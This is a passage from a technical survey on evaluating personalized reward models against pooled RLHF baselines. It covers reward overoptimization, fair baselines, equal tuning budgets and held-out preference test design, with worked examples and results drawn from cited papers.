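DPO and similar methods over-optimize too, even though they have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d (the square root of KL) fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

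Runs with a wide KL budget performed best after a quarter of an epoch. A pooled DPO baseline trained for a full epoch may therefore be well past its peak, although this depends on the method and the model. The largest model (6.9 billion parameters), for example, showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute DPO's vulnerability to its loss, which approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the starting model, because that model wrote all the responses in the data. Further away, training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of unlabelled responses. In a four-action toy problem, the effective penalty pushed the policy in nearly the right direction when β was large, but could push it the opposite way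 when β was small. Their remedy weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write those responses, compared with the starting model, and caps the weights to keep training stable. They report better results than standard DPO, especially at low β.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but they couldn't find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

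sqrt(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL budget. This agrees with the earlier finding that reward at first rises with the square root of KL. It adds that the useful budget is limited by the data, and that the limit grows only with the logarithm of M.

They tested the idea with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, sqrt(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain there. The square root's advantage was clearer for larger reward models with clean labels. The trend also held, with a looser fit, when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

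If the law holds for personalized rewards, the two methods being compared should have different KL budgets. The logarithm of 40 is 3.7 and that of 40,000 is 10.6, so a reward model trained only on one user's 40 pairs would support about a third as much KL as one trained on 40,000 pooled comparisons. A β that suits the pooled model would therefore over-optimize the individual one. Methods that learn shared components from everyone's data would presumably fall in between. This is a long extrapolation, since 40 pairs is far below the range that Aouad and colleagues tested. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

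No particular KL value marks a safe limit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 44% and then 33% over three early checkpoints, while its training reward rose and its KL divergence was still below 0.01. With only 84 examples, the early figures are uncertain, but by the end of training, accuracy on a held-out pool of 320 had fallen by 43 points. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model severely over-optimized at KL values that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had reached without immediately collapsing. Stopping a pooled and a personalized policy at the same KL therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

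### How a false gain arises

We assume that a pooled baseline's true reward, averaged over users, follows the reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4. Gao and colleagues found that learned reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so we set it equal to d.

| d | KL divergence | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 1.55 |
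| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.79 |

Suppose a personalized method has a true reward of 1.5. It beats the baseline by 0.71 if the researchers train the baseline to d = 10, but loses by 0.29 if they stop the baseline at its peak. The pooled reward model and the personalized method are the same in both cases, so the whole reported gain comes from training the baseline for too long.

This mistake is easy to make because the learned reward is still rising at d = 10. The risk is greater when a paper trains its baseline with reinforcement learning but applies the personalized reward through best-of-N. With N = 16, the personalized policy can't exceed d = 1.35, while the baseline's d is limited only by its training schedule.

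The comparison can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the baseline stops at its peak, with a true reward of 1.79, and the personalized policy follows the same curve out to d = 10. The personalized policy's true reward is 0.79, but its own reward model scores it at 10. That model would score the baseline's responses at about 1.79 if its errors average out on text that wasn't optimized against it. Using the personalized reward model as the judge would therefore show a large gain for personalization, even though the personalized policy's true reward is 1.0 lower than the baseline's.

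Averages can also hide harm to some users, because each user's reward has its own curve. If users with few preference pairs have b = 0.5, their true reward peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.72. Training everyone to d = 4.48, the best point for users with b = 0.4, lowers the true reward of users with few pairs by only 0.24 from that peak. Training everyone to d = 10 lowers it to −1.51, well below the starting model, while the other users still have 0.79. In this example, small errors in the stopping point do little harm, but large ones most affect the users with few pairs.

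Training reward doesn't reveal overfitting to the reward model. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca, with identical settings against four existing reward models of about that size. Training against Beaver-7B produced the highest average reward during training but the worst policy, while Starling-7B produced the lowest average reward and the best policy.

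| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Human verdict on the policy: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80 / 18 / 2 |

The accuracy column uses a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and the human judges compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccurate reward models. Reward models also don't share a common scale, so even two excellent ones could give training averages of −3 and 12 for equally good policies. The experiment doesn't prove that the Beaver policy over-optimized, since a reward model with below-chance accuracy would have trained it in the wrong direction from the first step. It does show that a pooled and a personalized method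 can't be compared by their training rewards. Held-out accuracy put the four policies in roughly the right order here, where the reward models differed greatly in quality.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, where developers can stop training the reward model when its loss on held-out pairs starts to rise. But each failure needs its own test data, so when the model has user-specific parameters, developers should hold out pairs from each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* builds such a split into training by inferring a user's tastes from one set of pairs and applying the result to another.

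A low validation loss doesn't guarantee that a policy can safely optimize against the reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared small reward models that differed only slightly in loss and found that the one with the highest loss wasn't overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

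Researchers need fresh judgments of the policy's output to know when to stop training it. Ranking accuracy on old pairs is a weak substitute, partly because those pairs may look nothing like what the current policy writes, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. The judgments used to choose a checkpoint also have to be separate from the final test. If five checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50%, and judges make 200 separate comparisons for each, the highest observed win rate will average about 54%. Reporting the best checkpoint's selection score for only the personalized method would therefore give it about four points from selection alone, which is one reason to tune both methods equally.

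Adjusting the KL penalty coefficient β may have much the same effect as choosing a checkpoint. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

Publishing the whole curve for each method, with true quality plotted against KL at several checkpoints, is more informative because readers can see whether each method has reached its peak and compare the two peaks. For best-of-N, this requires no policy training, only a larger pool of responses. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) bases a reliability measure for reward models on such curves. However, the curves require many human judgments. A curve with five points and 200 judgments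 at each takes 1,000 judgments per method, so a separate curve for every user is infeasible.

A second reward model, kept out of training, can serve as an easy check for overoptimization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimization by the gap between the scores from the reward model used in training and those from the held-out one. Both sets of scores first need a common scale, for instance by setting the starting policy's average to zero and its standard deviation to one. The check fails when both reward models make the same mistake. If both learned from annotators who liked apologies, neither will penalize a policy that apologizes in every reply.

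Ensembles have the same weakness. Developers train several reward models and optimize the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so the policy gains little from an error that only one model makes. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce the harm. For personalized rewards, it would take little compute to fit a user's few weights many times on random resamples of that user's pairs, and the spread would show how uncertain the weights are with only 30 pairs. But resampling can't correct a misleading set of pairs. If all 30 of a user's choices happened to favour the longer response, the user would appear to prefer long answers in every resample.

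Smoothed labels address overfitting during training. If the target for a pair is a probability t instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln(t/(1 − t)) and rises if the rewards move further apart. That difference is 2.2 for a target of 0.9 and 6.9 for a target of 0.999, which Cohere used for its most trusted pairs. Cohere gave trusted ties a target of 0.5 and based some of the other targets on how strongly annotators had preferred one response. Applying the same smoothing to every pair limits overconfidence but treats misclicks and sincere choices alike. Targets based on vote shares pose a problem for personalization. In the earlier seven-to-three example, a target of 0.7 suits a pooled model, but a personalized model trained on it couldn't learn which three disagreed.

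## Choosing baselines and giving them an equal budget

A personalized system usually differs from the RLHF system it is compared with in several ways. It has information about the user, and it may also have had more preference training or use more computation per response. Any of these differences could explain a win. Good baselines separate their effects, provided that each baseline is developed with the same data and care as the personalized system.

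### Eight baselines

In the table, "untrained" means without preference training. Such a model has usually already learned to follow instructions from written demonstrations.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | Everything the method adds to its starting point |
| Single-objective RLHF | The gain over a model that treats everyone alike, with information and method mixed together |
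| Untrained model with the user's preference in the prompt | Whether preference training adds anything to a plain instruction |
| RLHF model with the user's preference in the prompt | Whether the method uses the information better than a well-trained model that simply reads it |
| Pooled reward model on the same pairs | The contribution of the user-specific parameters |
| Individual reward models | The benefit of sharing data between users |
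| In-context baseline | The benefit of training on a user's past choices instead of putting them in the prompt |
| Personalized method with another user's data | Whether the gain depends on having this user's data |

The pooled reward model is the most informative baseline for a personalized one, because the two can share everything except the user-specific parameters. *Personalized RewardBench* makes this kind of comparison by training the same reward model with and without a summary of the user's persona.

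Researchers have to train the pooled model without user information from the start. Removing that information from a personalized model at test time is not a fair substitute, because a model that has learned to rely on an input does badly without it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a different task, in which a language model sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of six other articles from the same user. Removing the user's articles at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without them was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original. Removing them only at test time therefore roughly doubled the apparent benefit of knowing the user.

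*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used the shortcut and still found no gain from personalization. Its method, RBD, combines weights shared by all users with a personal deviation for each user. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.1 point. The shortcut tends to exaggerate the value of personalization, so its bias can't explain the lack of gain.

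Individual reward models require no new methods, and they came second on two of the three datasets in Dong and colleagues' comparison. If a study leaves out this baseline, a complicated method for sharing data between users can seem necessary when it isn't.

The in-context baseline needs little compute and uses the same past choices as the personalized method, but a small language model may be unable to use them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to read a user's past choices in the prompt. On UF-P-2, a dataset of simulated users, including those choices raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new pairs was only 53%. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompts, which describes a user with the opposite tastes. Averaged over models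 and datasets, 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. The models had apparently learned to exploit something in the histories other than which responses the user preferred, so beating such a baseline is little evidence in favor of a personalized method.

### Separating information from method

The first four baselines in the list form a two-by-two table. The scores are invented and stand for users' average satisfaction out of 100.

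| | No user information | User's preference in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No general reward training | Untrained model: 50 | Untrained model with preference: 62 |
| General reward training | RLHF model: 60 | RLHF model with preference: 74 |

Suppose an RLHF model with no information about the user scores 60 and a personalized method scores 71. Adding one sentence about the user to the RLHF model's prompt raises its score to 74. The personalized method therefore does worse than the simplest way of using the same information, but a paper that ran only the usual comparison, against the uninformed model, would report an 11-point gain.

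All four cells are necessary because the two effects aren't additive. Here, including the user's preference adds 12 points to the untrained model's score and 14 to the RLHF model's, perhaps because general reward training made the model better at following instructions. RLHF could also shrink the gain, since a model that has learned from pooled preferences to write long answers may keep doing so when a user asks for short ones.

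Li and colleagues' P-RLHF experiment used two baselines, each with an advantage the other lacked. The weaker was an ordinary DPO model with no user information, and the stronger was an untrained model with the preference in its prompt. A DPO model with the preference in its prompt would presumably have been harder to beat than either.

Written preferences can also make the comparison unfair to the personalized method. Someone who writes "this user wants short answers" has already worked out what the user wants, while the personalized method has to infer it from past choices. Losing to this baseline therefore doesn't show that the method failed to learn. For an equal comparison, the baseline's prompt should contain the same past choices, or a summary that a language model wrote from them. The written preference is still useful for estimating how well a given model could do with perfect knowledge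 of the user.

### Another user's data as a control

If a method has learned a user's individual tastes, the reward fitted to that user should predict their choices better than one fitted to someone else. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* scores each user's held-out pairs with both that user's reward and the reward of another user chosen at random. The user's own reward was about 40 percentage points more accurate for synthetic users with planted differences in taste, but the difference was about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

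A large difference between results with a user's own history and with another person's may not come entirely from taste, because the other person's history is usually about different subjects too. In Romanova and colleagues' news task, substituting a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. That left the model 7.9 points below the one trained without any history, so most of the drop came from the misleading history, and only 2.3 points came from losing the benefit of the right one. Substituting articles from a similar user lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. An artificial history that matched the original's categories and closely resembled its text lowered it by 0.9 points.

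The advantage also depended on whether the model had trained on the same people. In a separate experiment, using a user's own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points for users in the training data, but by 0.65 points for new users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). This was a classification task, so the differences may not be the same size on preference data. But the same problem arises whenever users write their own prompts.

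A better control replaces the user's data with another user's choices on similar material. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) matches records on the task, the content of the situation, its relevance to the current request, length and date, but not on what the user did. The same rule makes sense for preference pairs, because matching on choices too would tend to select someone with the same tastes and hide a real gain from knowing those tastes.

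When several people have judged the same pairs, the control is simpler, because the researcher can keep the pairs and substitute another user's labels. Reversing the user's own labels also keeps the subject matter fixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this reversal changed 78% of the predictions that their own method, P-TTT, had initially got right, compared with 14% for the in-context models. But some of that sensitivity is guaranteed, because P-TTT adjusts its weights towards a user's chosen responses and away from the rejected ones, and reversing the labels exactly reverses the adjustment. Its accuracy is better evidence. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model on UF-P-2, P-TTT scored 75.4% and the pooled model 49.9%. Among the other personalized methods, MRM, which learns a starting point that adapts quickly to each user, scored 69.6%, but VPL scored only 50.2% and GPO 50.5%.

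### Fixed weights and trade-off curves

Multi-objective methods also need a baseline that uses the best single set of weights for all users. Papers often use equal weights instead, which can inflate the apparent gain from personalization.

Suppose responses range from very short (s = 0) to very thorough (s = 1), with a thoroughness score of 1 − (1 − s)² and a brevity score of 1 − s². A user who gives thoroughness a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w is most satisfied at s = w, and any other length lowers that user's weighted score by (s − w)². If seven of ten users have w = 0.9 and three have w = 0.2, the best single length for the group is the average weight, s = 0.69, and the average loss is 0.103. A baseline that weights thoroughness and brevity equally would choose s = 0.5, for an average loss of 0.139. A method that gave every user their preferred length would gain 0.139 over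 that baseline, but about a quarter of the gain would come from the baseline's poorly chosen weights.

Researchers compare methods by training a policy at each of several objective weights and plotting its average scores on the two objectives against each other. The best of these points form a trade-off curve. If a new method produces a point beyond the curve, it has improved one objective without harming the other, which could benefit every user without any personalization. If its points lie on the curve, the gain comes from choosing a different point for each user. Researchers can't separate these two gains if they compare a whole curve with a single RLHF policy.

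The curve has limits as a baseline. A weighted sum can miss good compromises where the true trade-off curve bends inwards. The weights also depend on the scale of each reward, since doubling every brevity score has the same effect as doubling the weight on brevity. A multi-objective method that receives a user's true weights has a large advantage over a personalized one that must infer them from 30 choices.

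Researchers had proposed many special algorithms for handling conflicts between tasks in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization, matched or outperformed those algorithms. They suggest that many of the algorithms acted partly as regularizers. A method for reconciling users' preferences could likewise owe its gain to less overfitting.

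### What has to be equal

Weak baselines have been a problem for years in research on recommender systems, from which several personalized reward models borrow the central idea of describing people and items with a small set of shared factors. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), which identified 18 relevant papers on neural recommenders, attributes apparent progress partly to weak or poorly tuned baselines. Once a weak method becomes a standard baseline, later papers can beat it without improving on older, simpler methods. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019) found that none of the complex neural methods they tested was consistently better than existing techniques such as matrix factorization and linear models.

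To measure what user information adds, researchers have to give the personalized method and the baseline the same preference pairs, base model, reward-model initialization, compute, tuning effort, checkpoint-selection rule and search over KL.

Giving both methods the same number of preference pairs means also training the pooled model on the pairs that new users supply. If a personalized method adapts to 139 new users with 15 pairs each, the pooled model's training data should include those 2,085 pairs. They may not improve the pooled model much, but including them rules out extra data as an explanation for any advantage the personalized method has.

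A reward model can start from an ordinary language model or from one already trained on other people's preferences, so its starting point is a separate choice from the base model. Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, correctly predicted 64.0% of choices on Community Alignment before any training on that dataset, and RBD, fitted on top of Skywork, reached about 67%. If only the personalized method had started from Skywork, most of its apparent advantage could have come from the preference data Skywork had already learned from.

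The compute budget includes the compute used to generate responses. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average on the reward used to choose it, whether that reward is pooled or personal. A personalized method that chooses from 64 responses therefore needs a pooled baseline that also chooses from 64. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives every method the same 64 candidates for each prompt, so the methods differ only in which one they select. The difference between the paper's own ranking model and VPL was within noise.

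Tuning effort is harder to equalize because methods have different numbers of settings. A reasonable rule is to give each method the same number of training runs and choose its settings on validation data not used in the final test. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used 33 runs to tune RBD. Changing only the random initialization moved validation accuracy by roughly 3 points, while neighbouring settings differed by about 0.1. If those 3 points are a standard deviation, the best of 33 initializations would score about 6 points above the average by chance. Every setting was therefore started from the same initialization. Without that precaution, a search could give a tuned method an advantage of several points over a baseline that had only one run.

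RBD's comparison with LoRe wasn't fully equal. On Community Alignment, RBD beat LoRe by 6.2 points on held-out pairs (67% to 61%), although LoRe had higher accuracy on its training pairs (99.5% to 72.5%). The difference was mainly due to regularization, as the paper notes. RBD used penalties chosen by search, while LoRe ran with its optional penalty set to zero. The paper describes zero as the most favourable setting for LoRe because the penalty pulls it towards the existing reward model. But that model scored 64%, above LoRe's 61%, so some pull towards it might have helped.

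Both methods should use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, such as the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Training both for the same number of steps isn't an adequate substitute, because models with many user-specific parameters can overfit sooner. An equal search over KL means trying the same range of values for both methods and choosing each policy's stopping point with the same kind of fresh judgments. The chosen KL values may differ, since a policy trained on a noisy personal reward usually has to stop earlier.

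Unequal comparisons are legitimate when the question is which system to use. A company that already runs an RLHF assistant may want to know whether a personalized system would serve its customers better, given the data and compute each would have in practice. The company can let the new system use customers' histories, but it should also test the cheapest way of using them, such as adding them to the existing assistant's prompt, and report what each option costs. A win for the personalized system would justify switching, but it wouldn't show which difference between the systems was responsible. An unequal comparison can also support a claim about the method when the inequality favors the loser. If a personalized method wins with fewer preference pairs and less tuning than the baseline, those differences can't explain the win.

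### Pooled and personalized reward models in one set-up

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, ran one of the broader comparisons under shared conditions. They argue that training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so they studied reward models that could steer a fixed policy during generation. They trained the shared parameters on one group of users, adapted the personalized models to new users with a few examples, and tested every model on the new users' held-out pairs. The reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for TL;DR and about 0.5 billion for the other datasets.

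The TL;DR data had 10 training users with about 2,100 pairs each and 31 new users with 100 each. PRISM had more users but far fewer pairs per user, with about 22 for each of its 1,232 training users and 15 for each of its 139 new users. Rezk and colleagues built the third dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles. It has 485 training users and 126 new users, with about 49 pairs each. Each pair uses the researcher's own title as the "chosen" response and the title of a similar paper by someone else as the "rejected" one.

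The table gives held-out accuracy in percent, averaged over random seeds. LoRe-Alt uses the same reward formula as LoRe but alternates between training the shared components and training the users' weights. The separate networks are small user-specific models on top of a language model.

| Method | TL;DR | PRISM, one pair per user | PRISM, full test | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, using the last token | 73.7 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 85.0 |
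| Pooled, averaging over tokens | 38.7 | 62.1 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.6 |
| LoRe-Alt | not reported | 67.2 | 60.3 | 85.0 |
| PAL | 87.0 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 43.6 |
| Separate network per user | 76.8 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 65.3 |

Personalization clearly helps on TL;DR, where PAL beats the better pooled model by 13.3 points and LoRe beats it by 8.9. Conditions there favour personalization, since Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, and each training user supplied about 2,100 pairs. The separate networks also beat the pooled model on TL;DR but fall to chance on the full PRISM test, as expected when each new user has only about 15 pairs.

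The pooled model and LoRe-Alt tie at 85.0% on Pref-LaMP, but this is weak evidence about personalization. Only the chosen title belongs to the abstract, so a model can often pick it without knowing anything about the author. LoRe and LoRe-Alt differ by 19 points even though they can represent the same rewards. A paper that tested only LoRe would have reported a large win for the pooled model that was due to the training procedure. VPL scores 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. Since VPL could in principle ignore its user code and behave like a pooled model, this also suggests a training failure.

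The pooled baseline is just as sensitive to how researchers build it. On TL;DR, computing the reward from the last token gives 73.7%, while averaging over all tokens gives 38.7%. Every personalized method in the table would look like a large improvement over the weaker version.

PRISM is the main evidence in this comparison for a pooled lead on real people's choices, so the size of that lead needs checking. The headline figures, 77.9% for the pooled model and 74.3% for PReF, come from one test pair for each of 139 users, because calculating the paper's other measures was expensive. The standard error of the pooled accuracy is

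sqrt(0.779 · 0.221 / 139) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. The 3.6-point lead amounts to about five users. Both models judged the same pairs, so the uncertainty of the lead depends on how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 30 of the 139 pairs, its standard error would be about 3.9 points, larger than the lead itself.

On the full test split, the pooled model scores 64.5% and PReF 62.7%. The pooled model's accuracy is 13 points lower than on the single pairs, a gap of more than three standard errors, so those pairs were probably easier than the rest. With about 15 pairs per new user, the full split can't contain many more than 2,000 pairs. If the models disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error of the pooled model's lead is at least 1.1 points. A lead of 1.8 points is therefore too small to firmly establish that pooling is better on PRISM, but the result shows no gain from personalization.

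The comparison by Rezk and colleagues may understate how well the personalized methods perform. They used their own implementation of LoRe and don't describe searching for each method's best settings. Poor settings would probably harm the personalized models more, because those models have more settings to tune. They also changed PReF to score single responses, and PReF normally relies on several users judging the same responses, which the PRISM data lacks. The ranking might also change with larger reward models. However, the researchers' LoRe implementation closely matched the original code in one check (55.59% against 55.55%), and a fault in LoRe's published data preparation had inflated its original results.

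Model size and tuning seem unlikely to fully explain why personalization didn't help. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, tuned penalties and 15,754 held-out PRISM pairs, and also found no reliable gain from user-specific weights. As a check, it planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users by altering the numerical representations of their responses. With 15 pairs per user, rewards fitted to individual users reached 88% accuracy, against 57% for a single shared reward, so 15 pairs were enough to detect a strong, simple difference in taste. Any individual preferences in the original PRISM data must be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that a weighted sum of these features can't capture.

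## Building a held-out preference test

On PRISM, the same pooled model scored 77.9% on one pair per user and 64.5% on the full test, so the choice of test pairs can affect the score more than the choice of method. Researchers must also decide which users and prompts to keep out of training, how many of a new user's choices the models may learn from, and which data to use for tuning. Any of these decisions can change which method scores highest.

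### Which users and prompts to hold out

A user is known if the training data includes their earlier choices, and a prompt is known if the data includes anyone's judgment on it. Users and prompts can each be known or new, which gives four kinds of test.

| Test pairs | Claim that a good score supports | Likely leak |
|---|---|---|
| Known users, known prompts | The model can fill gaps in an existing user's record | Other users' choices between the same two responses |
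| Known users, new prompts | It can serve existing users on new questions | Near-identical prompts, or turns from one conversation |
| New users, known prompts | It can learn a newcomer's tastes on familiar questions | The popularity of each response, memorized in training |
| New users, new prompts | It can learn a newcomer's tastes and apply them to new questions | User profiles written from the whole history, test choices included |

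The easiest leak to overlook comes from responses that appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose 50 people judge the same pair, 40 of their judgments are in the training set, and 36 of those 40 favor response A. A model can memorize that A is popular and predict it for the other ten people with about 90% accuracy, without learning why people like it. A personalized model can also memorize which kinds of user chose A. Neither fact helps with a new prompt. The remedy is to divide the prompts before dividing the pairs, so that everything sharing a prompt, conversation or response falls into the same set.

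Shenfeld and colleagues follow this scheme for PReF, dividing both users and prompts into two groups. They train the model's shared components on the training users' choices on the training prompts, and validate on the same users' choices on new prompts. They then use each new user's choices on the training prompts to set that user's weights, and run the final test on new users' choices on new prompts.

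A personalized method can beat the pooled model for known users and lose to it for new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a PersonalLLM retest in which PReF reached 94.4% for known users, 4.1 points above the pooled model, but 81.1% for new users, 9.4 points below it. Bose and colleagues found the same pattern on PRISM, where PAL beat the pooled model by 6.8 points for known users (70.8% to 64.0%) and lost by 2.0 for new users (59.0% to 61.0%). Their overall figure averages the two groups and puts PAL 2.4 points ahead, which would mislead anyone choosing a method for new users.

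Accuracy can fall between known and new users for several reasons. In Bose and colleagues' PersonalLLM experiment, each known user supplied 45 training pairs and each new user only nine, so a fall there could come from fewer examples. On PRISM, both groups supplied just under four pairs each, so that can't explain PAL's drop of 11.8 points. The new users were also slightly harder to predict, since the pooled model lost 3.0 points on them and an existing reward model, with no further training, lost 1.5. The only explanation left for most of PAL's drop is poor adaptation to people it hadn't trained on.

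The number of held-out people also matters. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score how closely a text matches a sample of someone's writing. It divides 71 writers among training, validation and standard test sets, with no overlap, and adds a test on genres absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored about 94% on the standard test and 92.3% on the new genres. But the standard test has only five writers. If accuracy varies between writers with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over five of them has a standard error of 2.2 points, however many pairs each one supplies. The new-genre test has three writers, one of whom also supplied validation data.

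No reader expressed a preference in that dataset. The "correct" text is either something else by the same writer or the writing sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. If the test includes pairs with these altered samples, a model can solve them by finding the near-copy. The scores are therefore evidence that the model recognizes authorship, which is related to, but not the same as, knowing what a person wants to read.

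The way researchers choose the two responses in each pair also affects how hard the test is. In Bose and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, each pair contains the two responses, out of eight, that a simulated user scored highest and lowest. These are the easiest pairs to predict, and a product's candidate responses would usually be closer in quality. High accuracy on these pairs doesn't measure how well a model separates a user's first choice from their second.

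### Dividing a new user's choices

Each new user's pairs are split between an adaptation set, which the model learns from, and a test set. With about 15 pairs per user, as in PRISM, this split involves a trade-off. If ten pairs from each of 139 new users go to adaptation and five to testing, the test set has 695 pairs, and an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of at least 1.8 points. Reversing the proportions lowers that minimum to 1.3 points but leaves the model only five examples per user to learn from.

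Rotation avoids some of this loss. Researchers can split each user's 15 pairs into three groups of five, adapt on two groups, test on the third, and repeat until every pair has been tested once. The shared part of the model stays fixed, so only the few user-specific numbers need refitting. This produces 2,085 test results, each obtained after adapting on ten pairs.

Rotation ignores the order in which people made their choices. If a product will use past choices to predict future ones, testing on the latest choices is more realistic, because tastes and questions change over time. Shenfeld and colleagues tested on their volunteers' later choices, without telling the volunteers which choices were for the test.

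Some methods, such as PReF, choose their own adaptation questions. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 15 answers to PReF's questions were as useful as more than 40 answers to random ones. This advantage is legitimate, but a comparison should show it separately by also running PReF on the random pairs the other methods receive. Test pairs should never be chosen this way, since pairs that are informative for one model aren't a fair sample of what users will ask.

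The size of the adaptation set can decide the ranking, so it is best to vary it while keeping the test pairs fixed. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated Attributes data, VPL scored 78% with five answers per user and PReF 77%, a difference well within the error. With 20 answers, PReF led by 85% to 80%. (The paper's text describes these figures as a measure of ranking accuracy, but the table's caption calls them win rates.)

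The amount of training data per annotator needs the same treatment. Bose and colleagues' TL;DR experiment had 20 known annotators, who had each labelled about 4,000 pairs on average, but it trained the models on only 100 pairs from each. LoRe led the pooled model by 5.6 points. With 150 pairs per annotator, the lead fell to 2.8 points, mostly because the pooled model improved. About 2,000 training pairs per annotator were available, and the experiment doesn't show whether LoRe would still have led if the models had trained on all of them.

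### A separate set for tuning

Each setting that researchers choose using test accuracy slightly inflates that accuracy, so tuning needs its own preference pairs. Bose and colleagues define four sets (training and test pairs for known users, adaptation and test pairs for new ones), but none is for tuning. They may have set aside part of the training data for this, but the split itself doesn't show whether they did.

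To support a claim about new users, the tuning set should contain people who are absent from training. Known users' answers are a poor guide to settings such as the number of shared components or the penalty on a user's weights, because the best values depend on how much data the model has on each person. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six components when each user had supplied 40 answers. With five answers, the best number may well be smaller. Researchers can check by holding some users out of training, adapting the model to each with as many answers as a real new user will have given, and testing it on the rest of that person's answers.

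Held-out pairs from known users are sometimes enough for tuning. Rezk and colleagues had to choose a weight for how strongly each reward model steers text generation, because models trained with the same algorithm can produce rewards of very different sizes. For TL;DR and PRISM, they chose this weight using held-out pairs from the training users, which left the new users' pairs untouched. The pairs used for tuning could no longer give an unbiased accuracy for known users, but they didn't need that estimate for this experiment.

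### Why one average misleads

Even a clean split can give the wrong answer if researchers report only one number. Let q be the share of test pairs on which users disagree. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) · (accuracy on agreed pairs) + q · (accuracy on disputed pairs)

Suppose a quarter of the test pairs are disputed (q = 0.25). A pooled model that scores 85% on agreed pairs and 50% on disputed ones has an overall accuracy of 76.25%. A personalized model that scores 80% and 60% has an overall accuracy of 75%. The pooled model scores higher overall, although the personalized one is 10 points more accurate on disputed pairs, the only ones where knowing the user can help. The personalized model is 5 points less accurate on agreed pairs, perhaps because fitting individual users added noise.

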